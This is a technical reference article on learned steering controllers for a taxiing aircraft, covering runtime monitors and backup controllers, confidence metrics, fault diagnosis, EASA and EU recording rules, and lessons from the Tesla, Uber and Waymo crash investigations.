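# Confidence metrics and diagnosis after a learned controller violates a safety limit

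## Learned controllers, monitors and safety violations

A learned controller is a neural network or other trained model that sends commands to a physical system, such as a steering angle for a car, a rudder position for an aircraft or a torque for a robot's joint. Engineers use one when rules for the task are hard to write by hand, often because the input is a camera image. Nobody can predict what such a model will do with every image the camera may deliver, so builders often pair it with a monitor, software that watches the running system and can switch to a simpler controller. If the system still breaks a safety limit, how well investigators can explain the failure depends a good deal on what the monitor recorded and whether its confidence values were meaningful.

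The example used throughout is an aircraft that taxis at 10 m/s, is steered by a network from camera images, and must stay within 5 m of the centreline. These figures are illustrative, but the set-up resembles a real system. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes a NASA and Boeing study of centreline tracking. In that system, a deep network estimates the cross-track error (the sideways distance from the centreline) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the line), and a fixed-gain controller turns these estimates into steering. The tests used the X-Plane flight simulator and kept the speed below 5 m/s.

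The running example combines both steps into one network, which is a fair simplification. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) combines a taxiing network with its steering law, which is possible because the network's last layer and the steering law are both linear. The resulting network maps images of 8 by 16 pixels directly to rudder commands.

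### The closed loop

The controller and the aircraft together form a closed loop: each command moves the aircraft, and the move changes the next image. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, write the taxiing loop in three short formulas. Let p be the offset in metres, θ the heading error, φ the steering angle, v the speed, L the distance between front and back wheels, and Δt the time step. Then:

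p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ (with both angles in degrees)

This calculation uses the example's speed of 10 m/s, a wheelbase of 5 m and a time step of one second. The aircraft starts 3 m right of the line and points 2° further right. Correct estimates give a steering angle of −3.1°, to the left. After one second the aircraft has drifted out to 3.35 m, but its nose points about 4° back towards the line. After two seconds the offset is down to 2.6 m.

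Suppose a shadow across the markings leads the network to behave as if the offset and heading error were both zero, so it commands no steering. The aircraft moves 0.35 m sideways every second, and if the error persists, it passes the 5 m limit in under six seconds. No command in that run looks unusual, because a good controller steers straight ahead most of the time.

The control loop can also compensate for a network's errors. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2023), He and Schumann compared two networks for the NASA tracker. One had a small bias on one side of the line, and the other's estimates deviated substantially at large offsets on the opposite side. Both steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the fixed-gain controller compensated for these errors. A network's accuracy on single images is therefore a poor predictor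 of whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway, whether that accuracy is high or low.

### Training, and why the weights are not reasons

Engineers train learned controllers in two main ways. In imitation learning, they collect examples of situations paired with correct responses from an expert, which may be a human driver or a slower algorithm that needs more computation. They adjust the network's weights, its internal numbers, until its outputs match the expert's. In reinforcement learning, the model issues commands, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the results instead of being given the correct responses. The training algorithm shifts the weights towards commands that lead to more reward in the long run.

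Neither reinforcement learning nor imitation by itself ensures that a controller stays within a safety limit. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, list no intrinsic guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning, which works without a model of the physical system. A controller that stays near the centreline on 999 runs and leaves the taxiway on the next can still have an excellent average reward. For imitation, they tie any guarantee to extra measures, such as margins wide enough to allow for differences between the network's behaviour and the expert's. Imitation also covers only what the examples cover. One training set that He and Schumann examined contained typical runs down the runway, none of which broke a safety limit, so it had no examples of an aircraft entering halfway along.

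An engineer can find out why conventional flight software issued a command by tracing the code back to a written requirement. This doesn't work for a learned component, because its behaviour comes from data rather than written instructions. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a Collins Aerospace presentation, states that nothing in a learned component's source code traces to design intent. Size adds to the difficulty, and some networks are large. The taxiing network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) had about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. But small networks have the same problem. The stress-testing network above had only 32 units in its hidden layers, and no weight in it stands for a rule such as "steer left when the line is to the left".

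He and colleagues encountered this when they simulated a patch of dirt on the lens. They moved a black square around the camera image and recorded where it caused failures. The square did no harm over much of the image but did a lot near the horizon and close to the front wheel. They suspect that the network uses the area by the wheel to find the centreline. Although the weights could be inspected, the best available explanation of what the network relied on was still a guess based on its behaviour.

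### Properties, violations and margins

A safety property is a precise statement of what must never happen. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) defines it formally as a function that assigns true or false to a whole history of the system's states. For the taxiing aircraft, the property is that 5 − |p| never falls below zero. A safety violation occurs when the running system breaks its safety property.

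Whether a run counts as a safety violation can depend on the limit someone chooses. Boeing required its taxiing network to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centerline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). The tests let the aircraft start up to 8 m away, so it could violate that requirement immediately. The testers therefore weakened the requirement so that the aircraft had to get within 1.5 m inside ten seconds and then stay there. On the NASA tracker, He and colleagues varied the limit while keeping the system the same. Almost every run failed at 30 feet, about half failed at 40 feet, and none failed at 50 feet.

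5 − |p| is also the safety margin, the system's distance from the limit, which turns negative once the system breaks the limit. An aircraft can be unsafe even when its margin is positive. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) distinguish the states that satisfy the limit now from the smaller set from which the system can continue to satisfy it. They give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall yet but cannot avoid it. Similarly, an aircraft 4.9 m off the line and pointing 10° outward is still within the limit but about to break it, because it has 0.1 m to spare and a sideways speed of 1.7 m/s.

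### One cycle of runtime assurance

Runtime assurance means relying for safety on a monitor and a backup controller, without having to verify the learned controller itself. The backup controller is simpler and more thoroughly verified, and takes over when the monitor demands it. (Engineers also know this arrangement as the Simplex architecture. The aviation standard for it, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), has "complex function" for the learned controller and "recovery function" for the backup.)

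The arrangement also works when the controller is a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a ground-collision avoidance system, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Hobbs and colleagues, who describe the incident, also list the system's requirements, including that it record data about every activation.

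On the taxiing aircraft, the network turns each camera image into a steering command. Meanwhile, the monitor estimates the aircraft's offset and heading without using the network. Cofer's demonstration used GPS, inertial sensors and a conventional line-detection algorithm for this. The monitor may also check the design's assumptions, such as that the lens is clean and the image is about as bright as the training images. A switch sends the network's command to the wheels if every check passes. Otherwise, it sends the backup controller's command, which brakes the aircraft.

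The monitor must act before the aircraft's offset from the centreline reaches 5 m. Suppose, for illustration, that the backup controller brakes in a straight line at 2 m/s² after half a second's delay. From 10 m/s, the aircraft needs 30 m to stop. If it points 2° outward, it moves about 1.05 m sideways in that distance, so the switch has to come before the offset reaches 3.95 m. If it points 10° outward, it moves 5.2 m sideways, and braking cannot keep it within the limit even if it starts on the centreline. A threshold on the offset alone is therefore not enough. The monitor has to take account of the heading, or the backup controller has to steer as well as brake. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269* (2021), make the general point that the threshold depends on timing and on which situations the backup can still recover from.

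An unlatched design returns control to the network as soon as the alarm condition clears, which risks rapid switching back and forth. A latched design returns control only when a separate release condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the flight path is clear of the ground, and other systems stay latched until a human resets them.

There is decent evidence that this works. Cofer took a network trained only on morning images and deliberately used it at four in the afternoon, and the monitor stepped in to keep the aircraft safe. More recently, in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues kept a mobile robot safe under an imitation-trained controller. Their backup scheme also worked when they injected faults.

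Proving the learned controller safe would be preferable to relying on a runtime monitor and backup. Katz and colleagues proved that a taxiing network keeps its aircraft on the runway, but only for images that can be generated by a second network trained to imitate the camera. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that complete verification remains out of reach for realistic systems. Runtime assurance is limited too, because a suitable monitor or backup may not exist. Nagarajan and colleagues require, at every operating point, both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the system safe; where either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation there. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for a taxiing aircraft,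 which can simply stop, but this is much less obvious for an aircraft in the air.

### Four quantities that people confuse

A monitor may report several numbers that all sound like "how safe are we?", and they answer different questions.

- Decision confidence estimates how likely one command is to be close to correct for the current input: "there is a 90% chance that this steering angle is within 1° of the right one."
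- Safety confidence estimates the probability that the whole system stays safe over a stated period: "there is a 97% chance that the aircraft stays within 5 m for the next ten seconds."
- Safety margin is a distance: "the aircraft is 3.8 m off the line, so it has 1.2 m left."
- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: "of the 1,000 times the monitor gave 97%, the aircraft stayed within the limit about 970 times."

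Decision confidence and safety confidence can differ sharply. With the shadow on the taxiway, the network's decision confidence could be 99% throughout, since deep networks are often overconfident, while the margin shrinks by 0.35 m every second and any sensible measure of safety confidence falls sharply. When the aircraft is on the centreline in fog, moving at walking pace, decision confidence may be very low and safety confidence very high, because the aircraft can stop almost at once.

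A safety confidence figure also needs to state the period it covers. A 97% chance of staying safe for ten seconds is a very different claim from a 97% chance of staying safe for a whole taxi run. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, include the period in the definition by estimating, from a window of recent images, the probability that the system will be safe a fixed number of steps ahead.

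Unlike the others, calibration describes a source of probabilities over many cases, not a single moment. Calibration is also not sufficient for a useful monitor. If 95% of a fleet's runs are safe, a monitor that reports a 95% chance of safety on every run is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help pick which run to stop. An anomaly score is none of the four. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that when a detector flags an image of a stop sign as unlike the training data, it is still unclear how much that weakens a guarantee against collisions.

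### Where a violation can come from

In the NASA simulations, runs that began left of the centreline succeeded much more often than runs that began on the right. He and colleagues suggested looking for the cause in the coverage of the training data, the placement of the camera and the design of the controller. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) also reports lopsided failures in a taxiing network and traces them to the camera. The camera is on the right wing, so equal offsets to the left and right produce different images, and someone who checked only the steering commands would have attributed the failures to the network.

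Diagnosis is generally difficult because many faults can lead to the same violation. *Physical AI* (2026) lists failure modes for robots, and some of the entries below apply them to the taxiing aircraft.

| Source | How it could take the aircraft past 5 m |
|---|---|
| Learned controller | A clear, ordinary image still produces a wrong steering angle |
| Sensors | Dirt on the lens hides the markings near the front wheel |
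| Actuators | The steering motor stalls or overheats, and the wheel does not follow the command |
| Computing, communication and power | A missed deadline or lost packet leaves an old command in force |
| Monitor | A position error hides the drift, and the switch comes late or never |
| Backup controller | It takes over on time but needs more room to stop than the threshold allowed |
| Human | An operator turns the monitor off, or takes over and steers the wrong way |
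| Conditions outside the design | The aircraft taxis in afternoon light with a network trained on morning images |

The safety equipment, like the network, is a possible cause of a violation. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit, which must not cause the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to roll the aircraft inverted and pull down into the ground. Human causes often start with the equipment too. One pilot thought a single false pull-up would be enough to make pilots switch the system off.

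Operating conditions are the range and distribution of inputs for which the designers built and tested the controller (standards use the term "operational design domain"). A system can easily leave them without anyone noticing. With a 40-foot limit, the NASA tracker had a satisfactory success rate only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. Images taken earlier were darker than the training images, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow lay across the view. A violation at 3 p.m. can be correctly attributed to the network, the training set, and whoever allowed taxiing at that hour, and each attribution calls for a different repair.

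*A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) divides fault diagnosis into detection, isolation (where the fault lies) and identification (what kind of fault it is, and how large). An alarm at 5 m completes only the detection. The rest is post-hoc diagnosis, which means working out from recorded data what caused the violation. Certification rules give builders a legal reason to do this, and *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) gives a practical one. Good training makes failures rarer and less expected, so an explanation matters more when one does occur.

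## What certification rules require after a violation

Aviation authorities approve conventional flight software partly on evidence that every piece of it has a documented purpose, and nobody can produce that evidence for a neural network's weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with objectives on confidence, monitoring and recording. These objectives are still guidance, but EASA can make such objectives binding on a particular project.

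### The trace from requirement to code

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has five assurance levels. The strictest, level A, applies to software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how engineers working at level A derive high-level software requirements from system requirements, derive low-level requirements from those, and then write the source code. They must be able to trace every system requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that has no requirement behind it is a certification finding even if it works perfectly.

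Goodloe of NASA explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that tests of the most critical software must make every decision in the code, and every condition within a decision, take each of its possible outcomes. One aim is to show that the software does nothing unintended.

A programmer might get one sign wrong in the taxiing aircraft's steering law, so that the software computes −0.74p + 0.44θ. With the aircraft 3 m right of the line and pointing 2° further right, the software would command −1.3° instead of the required −3.1°. An investigator with the recorded offset, heading and command could calculate the required angle by hand, see the mismatch and go to the line of code that computes the steering angle. If the command matched the requirement, the investigator would check the requirement itself or the sensor readings instead.

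A learned controller still has the top of this chain, a requirement (stay within 5 m), and the bottom, a program that multiplies and adds numbers, which engineers can check in the usual way. The middle is missing because nobody derived any particular weight from a low-level requirement. In Goodloe's example, an engineer may have many gigabytes of bird photographs but no written specification of a hummingbird. Coverage testing is also less useful, because testers can easily choose inputs that activate every neuron but learn very little from doing so.

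A steering network with fixed weights produces the same command for the same image, apart from small numerical differences between processors, so an investigator can reproduce a wrong command by running the image again. Zietsman puts much of the blame on randomness, which affects language models that sample their answers but is mostly irrelevant to a steering network. Inspecting the weights won't show where the fault lies, so the investigator has to study the network's behaviour, which requires a record of its inputs and outputs.

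In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation directors, EASA (2026) acknowledged that learned behaviour may be "difficult to describe fully through flow-down of requirements". According to Zietsman, the industry standard now in preparation replaces the trace through code with a trace through the history of the data and the model. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) identifies a remaining problem in EASA's framework: how to trace from the whole system's operating conditions, through those set for its learned component, to the individual networks inside it.

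### EASA's objectives on confidence and recording

The main European text is Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It covers AI that assists people and AI that acts under human oversight. Its use cases include an auto-taxi system studied with Boeing. The section on explanations for engineers and investigators sets six objectives for the applicant, the company seeking approval. The right-hand column below applies them to the taxiing aircraft.

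| Objective | What the applicant provides | On the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the learned component's output, based on measurements or on quantified uncertainty | A percentage beside each steering command |
| EXP-05 | Monitoring that inputs stay within the operating conditions, in range and in distribution | Checks on the brightness of each image and on the mix of images over time |
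| EXP-06 | Monitoring that outputs stay within the specified performance limits | A check on each steering angle |
| EXP-07 | Monitoring that confidence stays at the specified level | An alarm when the percentage drops below, say, 90% |
| EXP-08 | A record of the results of EXP-05 to EXP-07 | The outcome of each check, stored |
| EXP-09 | Means to record, and later retrieve, the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user | Stored images, commands and pilot actions |

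EXP-05 refers to both "range and distribution". A single dark image may be within the permitted range of brightness, but a whole afternoon of dark images is a shift in distribution, which a check that looks at one image at a time will miss.

In the terms of this reference, EXP-04 is about decision confidence. None of the six objectives calls for safety confidence. Nor does the wording of EXP-04 include a test of calibration. A network that reports 99% while a shadow leads the aircraft off the taxiway could arguably satisfy EXP-04 and EXP-07 throughout. (An assessor could object that such a figure isn't really "based on actual measurements", but would have to argue the point.)

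EXP-08 covers the results of the monitoring, but for EXP-07 that result could be a simple flag for "confidence acceptable" or "confidence too low". Values of 89% and 12% would then be recorded the same way, although an investigator would follow up on them differently. A builder should therefore store the number as well as the flag.

### Who uses the recording

EASA distinguishes three uses of the recorded data and allows one recording system to serve more than one. For each use, it lists anticipated means of compliance (MOC), which are methods it expects to accept for meeting an objective. Under MOC EXP-09-1, which applies to every use, recording starts automatically, no later than the AI-based system starts, and continues for as long as the system operates.

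The operator, such as an airline, uses the data to check that its day-to-day use of the system is safe. This check is part of the operator's safety management, much like the flight data monitoring that operators of some large aeroplanes must already do, and it doesn't require a crash-protected recorder.

The designer uses data from daily operation to find departures from expected behaviour. EASA's example is drift, where the inputs in service gradually move away from the conditions assumed in the design. EASA says this monitoring serves "continued operation approval".

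MOC EXP-09-2 covers both the operator and the designer. The data must be sufficient to detect a deviation and to establish its nature, its time and, where applicable, its severity. They must also allow someone to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it, since the cause often lies in that earlier period. In the shadow example, the aircraft drifts for almost six seconds before it crosses the limit, and a recording triggered by the crossing would miss the entire drift. The data must also show trends over longer periods. MOC EXP-09-3 adds practical access, calling for timely and complete data, tools that make the data readable to a person, and the ability to analyze data across many runs automatically.

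Official accident investigators use the recorded data to reconstruct the events before an accident or serious incident. Their purpose is to prevent accidents, not to establish individual responsibility. Under MOC EXP-09-4, the data must let them reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, identify any unexpected behaviour that helps explain the event, and see when cooperation between the system and its user broke down. Seeing when cooperation broke down may require voice recordings or images of what the user did at the workstation. Under MOC EXP-09-5, an airborne system needs a crashworthy memory that holds its data for long periods without power, along with means of finding the memory and tools for reading it if it is damaged.

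EXP-08 includes the monitoring results in the data for MOC EXP-09-2, which operators and designers use. But MOC EXP-09-4, which is for accident investigators, mentions inputs, outputs and unexpected behaviour, not confidence values or monitor results. A builder who followed the wording exactly could therefore keep the confidence values only in ordinary memory and lose them in a crash, when investigators would need them. Writing them to the crashworthy memory as well is an easy precaution.

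### What became of the guidance

EASA describes Issue 02 as not yet definitive guidance. But it can require applicants to meet such objectives by attaching a special condition to a certification project when the existing rules don't cover a new technology. EASA wrote one such condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after applicants proposed to build neural networks into their aircraft systems. It requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective in Chapter C of the Concept Paper, at that time Issue 01. EASA confirms in its AI Roadmap 2.0 that certification projects already use the concept papers in this way. Which objectives apply depends on how critical the system is and how much authority it has.

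EASA is developing formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as its response to the EU's AI Act. According to EASA's description in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. EASA lists uncertain outcomes among the problems, but its description doesn't mention a requirement to attach a confidence value to each output. Until a final text settles whether this is required, EXP-04 is the safer target for a designer.

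The proposal also bars safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service, which should make diagnosis easier. Engineers train them offline and introduce updates through a controlled and documented process. An investigator can therefore identify exactly which version of the network was running and, if the designer has kept it, use it in a replay.

NPA 2025-07 is a general framework, and a second proposal is meant to connect it to the existing rules for each part of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal would come in 2026. EASA's conference paper for September 2026 lists NPA 2025-07 among the agency's recent work but does not list the second proposal.

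In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and took comments until 12 August. It adds advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent, and reinforcement learning. The draft also renumbers many objectives, so citing one by number is ambiguous without naming the issue. For example, LM-10, on verifying a trained model against its requirements, has become SU-LM-11.

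The industry standard will have two numbers, ED-324 from the European body EUROCAE and ARP6983 from its American partner SAE. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, named after the working group responsible for the standard, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and use cases are due on 30 June 2027, along with an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Developers of controllers trained this way will therefore probably wait longest for usable advice.

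### The AI Act and the UN driving rules

The EU AI Act is less demanding about what a record must contain. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. A draft European standard, *prEN 18229-1*, groups the events to log similarly. The Act prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. Article 15 requires providers to declare the accuracy of the system as a whole, which is different from a confidence value for each output.

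Article 73 of the Act requires providers to investigate serious incidents and report them within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases. Until they have informed the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A team could easily breach this rule by retraining a failed network overnight and overwriting the old one.

The Act applies to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that new aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 12. NPA 2025-07 is the first result of this amendment.

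UN Regulation No. 157 governs automated lane keeping in cars. The car must store an entry each time the system is switched on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, or detects a collision or a severe failure. Each entry has a date and time, and some also have a reason. Manufacturers must monitor incidents in service and report critical ones to the approval authority. These entries work well for establishing whether the car or the human was driving. On the taxiing aircraft, a log of this kind alone would show that the network was steering when the aircraft left the taxiway, but would contain nothing about the shadow.

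Of these texts, only EASA's Concept Paper calls for a confidence value. The AI Act and Regulation No. 157 require records of events, and a builder could comply with both without estimating confidence.

### Does a verified backup make diagnosis unnecessary?

If a verified monitor and backup controller keep the aircraft safe whatever the network does, engineers could reasonably ask why they should spend months diagnosing the network's failure.

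The best case for this view is *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from the German Aerospace Center (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). It covers two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. In each, a large table lists the correct advice for every combination of inputs on a grid. The researchers trained small networks to reproduce the table, compared the networks with it at every grid point, and stored each mismatch in a correction table that the system checks before using the network. The networks got 99.65% of the entries right for turns and 97.77% for climbs and descents, and the correction tables supplied the rest. With this design, even the poorest network can be certified, because a worse network only needs a bigger correction table.

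Within its limits, this answer is complete without an explanation of why the network got 2.23% of the entries wrong. But it guarantees agreement with the original table only at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds the actual situation to the nearest grid point. The version for turns also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. If two aircraft came too close despite the system, investigators could rule out an uncorrected network error at a grid point, provided the software was built as designed. They would still have to consider the rounding, the speeds, the sensors, the pilot's response and the advice in the original table.

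The method also requires a table of correct answers. A camera-based controller has no such table, and there are too many possible inputs to list. Even an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades per pixel has about 10^308 possible versions.

The general reply to the objection follows from the form of a safety argument for runtime assurance, which is "if these assumptions hold, the aircraft stays within 5 m". If the aircraft goes beyond 5 m, at least one assumption was false or the reasoning was faulty, but we can't tell which from the violation alone. For example, the backup controller from the previous section starts with the aircraft 3.95 m from the line and should stop it just inside the limit. In each row below, one assumption fails and the others hold.

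| Assumption | Value in the safety argument | Actual value | Final offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 2 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² | 5.3 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.5 s | 1.4 s | 5.3 m |
| Error in the measured offset | None | Reads 0.3 m too low | 5.3 m |
| Heading away from the line | 2° | 2.6° | 5.3 m |

The aircraft stops in the same place every time, but the right repair depends on the cause. The operator might need to ban taxiing on wet surfaces, or the designer might need to add a faster computer, a better position sensor or a threshold that depends on heading. A designer who chooses the wrong repair leaves the false assumption in place on every other aircraft of the type.

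It is tempting to add that the authority must withhold approval until the designer knows the cause. EASA's Concept Paper contains no such rule in its section on recording. It does tie the designer's monitoring to continued approval. Separately, the EU's general rules on aircraft design, known as Part 21, require the holder of a design approval to investigate the reason for a design deficiency behind a reported occurrence, and to report the result. The practical effect is probably much the same. The approval rested on an argument that has turned out to be unsound, and a designer who cannot identify the false assumption has no sound argument to replace it. (An authority could still let the aircraft fly under tighter limits in the meantime, for instance at a speed so low that all four assumptions in the table have room to spare.)

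Goodloe argues that a device that records why a learned system behaved as it did is sound engineering and provides valuable forensic evidence, but doesn't really improve the assurance process. This is right before the first approval, since a recorder adds no evidence that the aircraft is safe. The argument is less convincing after a violation, when the recording may be the only evidence of which assumption failed.

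The objection is stronger when the monitor steps in and the aircraft stops safely. The safety argument has then held, and a full investigation of every such stop would be excessive. But the network's errors still affect the overall risk, because each one is a demand on the monitor and backup. Suppose the monitor and backup fail once in 10,000 demands. If they have to intervene once in 1,000 runs, the aircraft breaks its limit about once in ten million runs. If afternoon light raises the interventions to one run in ten, the aircraft breaks its limit about once in 100,000 runs, a hundred times as often, even though the monitor and backup are as reliable as before. The designer can catch this before any aircraft leaves a taxiway, but only by counting the interventions and finding out what they have in common. The trend data in MOC EXP-09-2 are well suited to this.

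## What recorded data has settled in driving investigations

Two US agencies investigate failures of automated cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can demand a recall. The NTSB used recorded data to establish within weeks that a driver had overridden his car's software. In an older case, the data showed how a test car wrongly predicted a pedestrian's path. So far, recorded data has been less decisive about whether a manufacturer's repair worked.

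### The Texas house crash

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, drove straight through the junction at the end of its street, hit a house and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to the Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, confirms that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver remains responsible. But data recovered from the car indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. If the log had recorded only whether the software was on, investigators would have had reason to focus on the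 software instead of the driver.

Tesla had the data first, and three days after the crash its head of AI wrote on X that the driver had floored the accelerator, reached 73 mph and kept pressing after the impact, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The NTSB's report came more than three weeks later and matches that account on the accelerator and the speed. The match is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be, because both accounts rely on data from the same car. Security camera footage provides a separate check on the car's path, but not on the accelerator.

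The data don't show why the driver pressed the accelerator. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". An unconscious driver and an impatient one could produce the same pedal reading, so investigators would need other evidence, such as medical records or cabin video. The preliminary report also doesn't establish whether the software was still steering. The Next Web's summary says the NTSB blamed the driver for the crash, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

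### The 2018 death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with a human operator behind the wheel.

The investigators had unusually good data. According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber supplied the driving system's log and played back the sensor data at the investigators' request. Cameras had filmed the road and the operator. The Volvo's own control modules had stored 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and the investigators confirmed that the car's recorded motion matched Uber's log.

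The log records the system's classification of the woman and its prediction of her path. After radar first detected her, the classifications came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
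| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, whenever an object's classification changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. The system treated an object classed as "other" as stationary, and generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the system treated her as a new object after each change. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

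The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because of concern about false alarms. After that second, it planned only a gentle slowdown, because the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision and the design didn't allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe.

The logged speeds allow an estimate of how much the delay mattered. Uber limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 m to stop at 2.5 seconds before impact and had about 48 m. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it needed about 40 m and had about 22 m. A correct prediction at 2.5 seconds would therefore have left just enough distance to stop, if the car had braked at once.

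The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a recorder that stored only faults would have recorded nothing. The NTSB could explain the failure because the log included intermediate results, and because Uber's engineers could describe the rules that turned those results into a plan. The published reports don't explain why the classification kept changing. The classifier was almost certainly a trained model, and the investigators had its outputs but no explanation of how it reached them.

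Uber and Volvo each used simulations to test what might have prevented the death. Uber ran the sensor data through its software of September 2018 and reported that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That version kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed and no longer held back braking. It also contained other changes, so the result is good evidence for the new version as a whole but doesn't show which change made the difference. Volvo simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so these figures are probably optimistic.

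The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The camera facing her showed that she looked down six seconds before impact and didn't look up until about one second before it. The NTSB also found that Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators contributed. The driving system's log alone could not have supported either conclusion, which is a good argument for recording the operator as well as the controller.

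### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and stay stopped. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report about a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off.

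Waymo gave its diagnosis in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature for making way for priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated every affected car so that making way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

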